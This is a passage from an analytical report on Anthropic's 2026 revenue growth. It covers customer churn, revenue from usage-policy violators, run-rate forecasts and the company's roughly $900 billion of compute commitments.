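Morningstar's analyst called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers come back because Claude is useful to them, but many could stop at short notice. Sacra writes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Cursor and GitHub Copilot let their users choose among several companies' models, so Anthropic can lose usage even if both remain customers.

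Some customers are also replacing Claude with models of their own. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This lets Cursor control its costs and depend less on a supplier whose Claude Code competes with its editor. Anthropic also competes with Spellbook, which makes contract-review software. Sacra cites a Forbes report from November 2026 that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic may still gain more than it loses if it wins these companies' end users, but each new product gives another group of API customers a reason to leave.

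程 points out that a company that replaces a model throughout its systems has to pay for the migration, and that many large customers want several models anyway. Those customers may use Claude less without dropping it.

By Anthropic's own estimate, customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms brought in $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion between January and September 2026, or 5% to 7% of the total. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it earned this money before it restricted or ended the customers' access.

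Some outside experts believe that much of Anthropic's revenue came from distillation, Fried reports. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of queries and trains another model on the answers. If they are right, some of Anthropic's customers were paying for answers to train models that could compete with its own.

EconoTimes says that the estimate is not a forecast of lost sales, and that Anthropic has not said how much of this revenue stricter enforcement would remove. Losing all of it would cost the company less than it gained in October 2026, when the run rate rose by 14%. But the estimate covers only the violators Anthropic has identified, so the true share could be higher.

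The breadth of the customer base is the best evidence on the other side. Half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and according to Fried, those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. They could spend several times as much before Claude became a large cost, and most would save little by giving it up. Axios reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending company. With thousands of large accounts, Anthropic can lose a customer like Spellbook without much effect on its total revenue. A better model from a rival is a bigger risk because it could draw usage away from many accounts at once.

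Contracts offer some protection against that. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic has been moving business customers to non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Contracted revenue not yet earned rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Quarterly revenue grew 47%, so the contracts covered a smaller share of the business in September than in June. At September's pace of sales, $13.8 billion is about ten weeks of revenue. Anthropic also gives these customers lower token rates in exchange for their commitments.

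## What the growth shows about future AI revenue

Forecasters and Anthropic's own leaders treat the company's revenue as evidence that AI will soon matter to the whole economy. Their argument has three premises:

1. Revenue tracks the useful work that AI does. Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, note that customers pay almost $10 billion a month for Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and they take this as a measure of how useful the models are.
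2. Revenue has multiplied every year for several years. Anthropic put its own growth at more than tenfold a year in the February 2026 statement that Willison quotes. You and Bye make a more modest claim about Anthropic and OpenAI together.
3. The growth will last. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces better AI. They leave open how long the loop will run. Anthropic's leaders have bet on it by signing about $900 billion of commitments, mostly for compute. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

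### Revenue as a measure of useful work

A company that pays $3 for a coding task presumably expects the result to be worth at least $3. If customers judge this correctly, revenue is a lower limit on the value of the work.

When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than the amount of work done. If a customer runs 1,000 tasks at $3 each and then 1,500 at $1.80, it gets 50% more work done, but its bill falls from $3,000 to $2,700.

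Trial spending has the opposite effect. Some companies buy tokens to find out whether an agent is useful, so their spending reflects hope more than results. Fortune (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 executives, who reported larger productivity gains than researchers could measure from indicators such as company revenue. The bank's explanation was that output takes time to catch up, but the executives may instead have been too optimistic.

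National statistics do not show much productivity gain from AI yet either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. In November the economist Jason Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that there are signs of productivity gains from AI but that they are "debatable and not large".

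These findings are compatible with customers getting good value. Furman puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year, which implies a GDP of about $33.6 trillion. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is 0.24% of that. If all its customers were American and got $2 worth of work for every dollar they spent on Claude, their net gain would also be 0.24% of GDP, which economists would struggle to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity. Anthropic's revenue would have to be several times larger before weak productivity figures would be strong evidence that customers were getting poor value.

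Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it compute. Ehsan points out that they get part of their investment back as cloud revenue, which makes it unclear how much Anthropic would buy from them without that investment. In April 2026, according to InterCapital, Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new investment on top of an earlier $8 billion, while Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic has also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, Rijo reports.

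This circular spending inflates the investors' sales much more than Anthropic's. If Amazon invests $10 and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, Amazon books $10 of revenue and Anthropic books none, because Anthropic's revenue rises only when somebody buys Claude. Investors' money could still raise that revenue by letting Anthropic sell below cost, but the operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was only about 4% of revenue, so customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs.

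### Anthropic's growth and the industry's

Anthropic's growth overstates the industry's if some of its sales came at OpenAI's expense. You and Bye therefore add the two companies' run rates together. They believe the two companies make up most of the frontier AI market, and they cite an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026.

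| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | $2.1bn | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5bn | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30bn | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105bn | 7.5× |

The last growth rate, 7.5-fold a year, is extrapolated from about seven and a half months in which the combined run rate rose 3.5-fold. OpenAI's run rate also nearly doubled over those months, from about $21 billion to $40 billion, so Anthropic did not grow mainly by taking OpenAI's existing revenue.

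You and Bye had thought it natural to expect yearly growth to slow from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20% to 30% of a mature technology company. They call the acceleration of 2026 "simply astonishing" and now take seriously both the possibility that coding agents caused a temporary surge and the possibility that AI will keep growing until it has transformed the economy. They don't give a revised growth forecast, but they predict that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models keep improving until then, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops at that point.

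Growth may have slowed. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but then took around four months to double again.

Later figures make the slowdown clearer. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* attributes the $40 billion figure for OpenAI to an internal message by its co-founder Greg Brockman. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. The October figure for OpenAI below assumes that its run rate stayed flat over those two months.

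| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the end of July | $65bn | $40bn | $105bn |
| End of September | $71bn | $50bn | $121bn |
| End of October | $81bn | $50bn | $131bn |

The combined total grew by about 7% a month in August and September and by about 8% in October. That is an annual rate of about 2.4×, down from 7.5× in the months before.

Each company's own figures are much less steady than the total. OpenAI grew by 25% in August and September while Anthropic grew by 9%, and in October Anthropic grew by 14% while OpenAI did not grow. This pattern would fit customers moving their new spending to whichever company had the better models at the time. The total could also be steady by chance, since there are only three rounded data points.

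OpenAI reports Azure sales net and Anthropic reports cloud sales gross, so customers switching from OpenAI to Anthropic can look like market growth. If a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI's models on Azure to Claude, the combined run rate rises by $80 even though the customer spends no more. The market has therefore probably grown somewhat less since 2024 than the combined run rate has, but this effect is far too small to explain a fiftyfold rise.

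### One year ahead from $81 billion

The simplest forecast takes the growth over some recent period, scales it to a year and applies it to the latest run rate:

yearly growth = (run rate at the end ÷ run rate at the start)^(12 ÷ number of months)

From the end of July to the end of September, Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion, or by a factor of 1.092. Compounded over the six two-month periods in a year, that is growth by a factor of about 1.7, which would take $81 billion to about $138 billion, though growth rates from other periods give very different results.

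| Basis | Change | Yearly growth | Run rate on 31 October 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August and September 2026 | $65bn to $71bn in 2 months | 1.7× | $138bn |
| August to October 2026 | $65bn to $81bn in 3 months | 2.4× | $195bn |
| Recognized revenue, second to third quarter | $11.555bn to $16.956bn in 3 months | 4.6× | $375bn |
| October 2026 alone | $71bn to $81bn in 1 month | 4.9× | $394bn |
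| Anthropic's statement of February 2026 | Tenfold a year | 10× | $810bn |
| January to October 2026 | $9bn to $81bn in 10 months | 14× | $1.1tn |

The highest result is about eight times the lowest. Forecasts based on short periods are unreliable because the formula compounds any error in the growth over those periods. If the run rate on 30 September was $72 billion instead of $71 billion, the forecast based on October alone drops from $394 billion to about $333 billion. Forecasts based on long periods are steadier but include the surge of early 2026, which had ended by August. Growth in recognized revenue also includes some of that surge because it is measured between averages for whole quarters.

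The three months from August to October are the best compromise because they include both the weak late summer and the strong October. Over those months, Anthropic also grew at the same pace as the two companies combined. If growth does not slow any further, the run rate would reach about $195 billion in a year's time.

Cape Fear Advisors ran a similar exercise before Anthropic published the October figure. They estimated recognized revenue for the following year at $193 billion or more using any of the growth rates they measured from the filing, but at only about $82 billion if quarterly growth kept shrinking in the same proportion as it did between the second and third quarters, to about 15%, then 5%, and so on. The October figure makes that path look too pessimistic, since Anthropic would bring in $81 billion in a year even if revenue stayed at October's level.

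A second year of tenfold growth would take the run rate from $810 billion to about $8.1 trillion by October 2028, roughly a quarter of current US GDP. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic sells worldwide and GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys from others. The prospectus puts the global value of knowledge workers' work at more than $40 trillion in 2025, a figure that Cape Fear Advisors trace to those workers' wages. Anthropic would have to collect a fifth of that sum, and employers would be unlikely to pay so much unless AI was doing a large part of the work.

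You and Bye calculate that even if growth slowed to a tripling every year, revenue from frontier AI would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast. They argue that within those six years, either growth will slow further or AI will reshape the economy.

### Falling demand growth or scarce compute

You and Bye base their case for a slowdown on what happened after ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023. Its growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. Coding agents may follow the same curve. They became good enough for wide use around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Once most programmers have them, another surge would need another advance, such as agents that can handle large projects or automate office work in general.

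How soon growth fades depends partly on whether it comes from better models or from more people adopting existing ones. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so adoption could continue to grow even if models stop improving. But Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus that models released in the six months to 30 September accounted for over 80% of third-quarter revenue. That suggests Anthropic depends on releasing new models regularly, although many customers routinely switch to the latest version and might have kept paying for the old one without a new release.

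The main reply is that Anthropic could have sold more with more compute. When it raised $65 billion in May, Anthropic (2026) said the money would help it "expand compute to meet growing demand for Claude". It then paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which it would have had no reason to do if its servers were idle.

The accounts give this reply only limited support. Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure costs fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, which implies that those costs rose by about 77%, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose by 47%. For capacity to have grown only as fast as sales, the average price of compute must have risen by about 20%. The expensive short-term contracts make that possible, and some of the new capacity may have gone into training models instead of serving customers. But Nolan reports price cuts and discounts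 during the quarter, and a seller with more customers than it can serve does not usually lower its prices.

OpenAI's experience in the autumn also suggests that demand is limiting growth. Landymore reports that insiders attribute its flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending, and that its newest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut. A shortage of compute probably limited Anthropic's growth in the spring, when its sales more than doubled in a quarter, but by late summer demand seems to have become the more important limit.

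Anthropic expects its models to keep improving. Rijo quotes a warning in the amended prospectus that the company may "imminently" reach the threshold it set for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If that happens, the past year's growth will be a poor guide to the next year's, and revenue growth could speed up again despite the company's warning of a slowdown.

### What the compute commitments require

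Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows what it will sell. At a conference in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still meet its obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts these remarks alongside the totals in the November filing:

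| Period | Purchase and lease commitments |
| --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449.3bn |
| Total | $900.9bn |

Amodei spoke before Anthropic signed some of its largest deals, including the one with Amazon in April 2026, so his remarks do not show that the present total would be safe if growth were low.

In the first version of the prospectus, Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth a total of $630 billion. About $441 billion of that, or 70%, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it whatever happens to sales, even if it does not use the capacity.

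Other contracts are easier to leave. SpaceX rents computing clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, which protects Anthropic if demand falls but also lets SpaceX take the capacity away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the published total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

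From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, it needs revenue of about $200 billion a year, which is 2.5 times October's run rate. It would reach that level in about a year at its August to October 2026 pace, or by the middle of 2028 at the slower pace of August and September. The company's own forecast for 2028 is similar, at $190 billion to $200 billion. Anthropic can therefore pay for its compute without growing tenfold in a year again, but it needs to keep growing.

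If sales stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion and owe $451.6 billion under its commitments. Its other costs, at roughly the third-quarter level without the donation charge, would add nearly $100 billion, leaving a shortfall of a little over $200 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and raised another $81 billion in its listing. That might just cover the shortfall, with almost nothing left, but only if few of the payments outside the published total came due in those years.

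Shareholders need more growth than the suppliers do. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyzes private companies, calculated that the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic has to grow about 50% to 60% a year from October's run rate to reach that. Investors in the November listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so they are counting on faster growth or higher margins.

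A shortfall would also hurt the companies that build and finance data centers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $41 billion to build and that the US buildout will take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The largest technology companies can no longer fund this from their cash flow, so more of the money comes from leases, private credit and other borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that investors in these projects depend on a few tenants. A data center built for Anthropic may be hard to rent to anyone else if demand for AI has weakened everywhere.

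Furman simulated what would happen to the US economy if the data center boom ended and the stock market lost its AI gains. Growth was about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, a moderate loss that would not amount to a recession.
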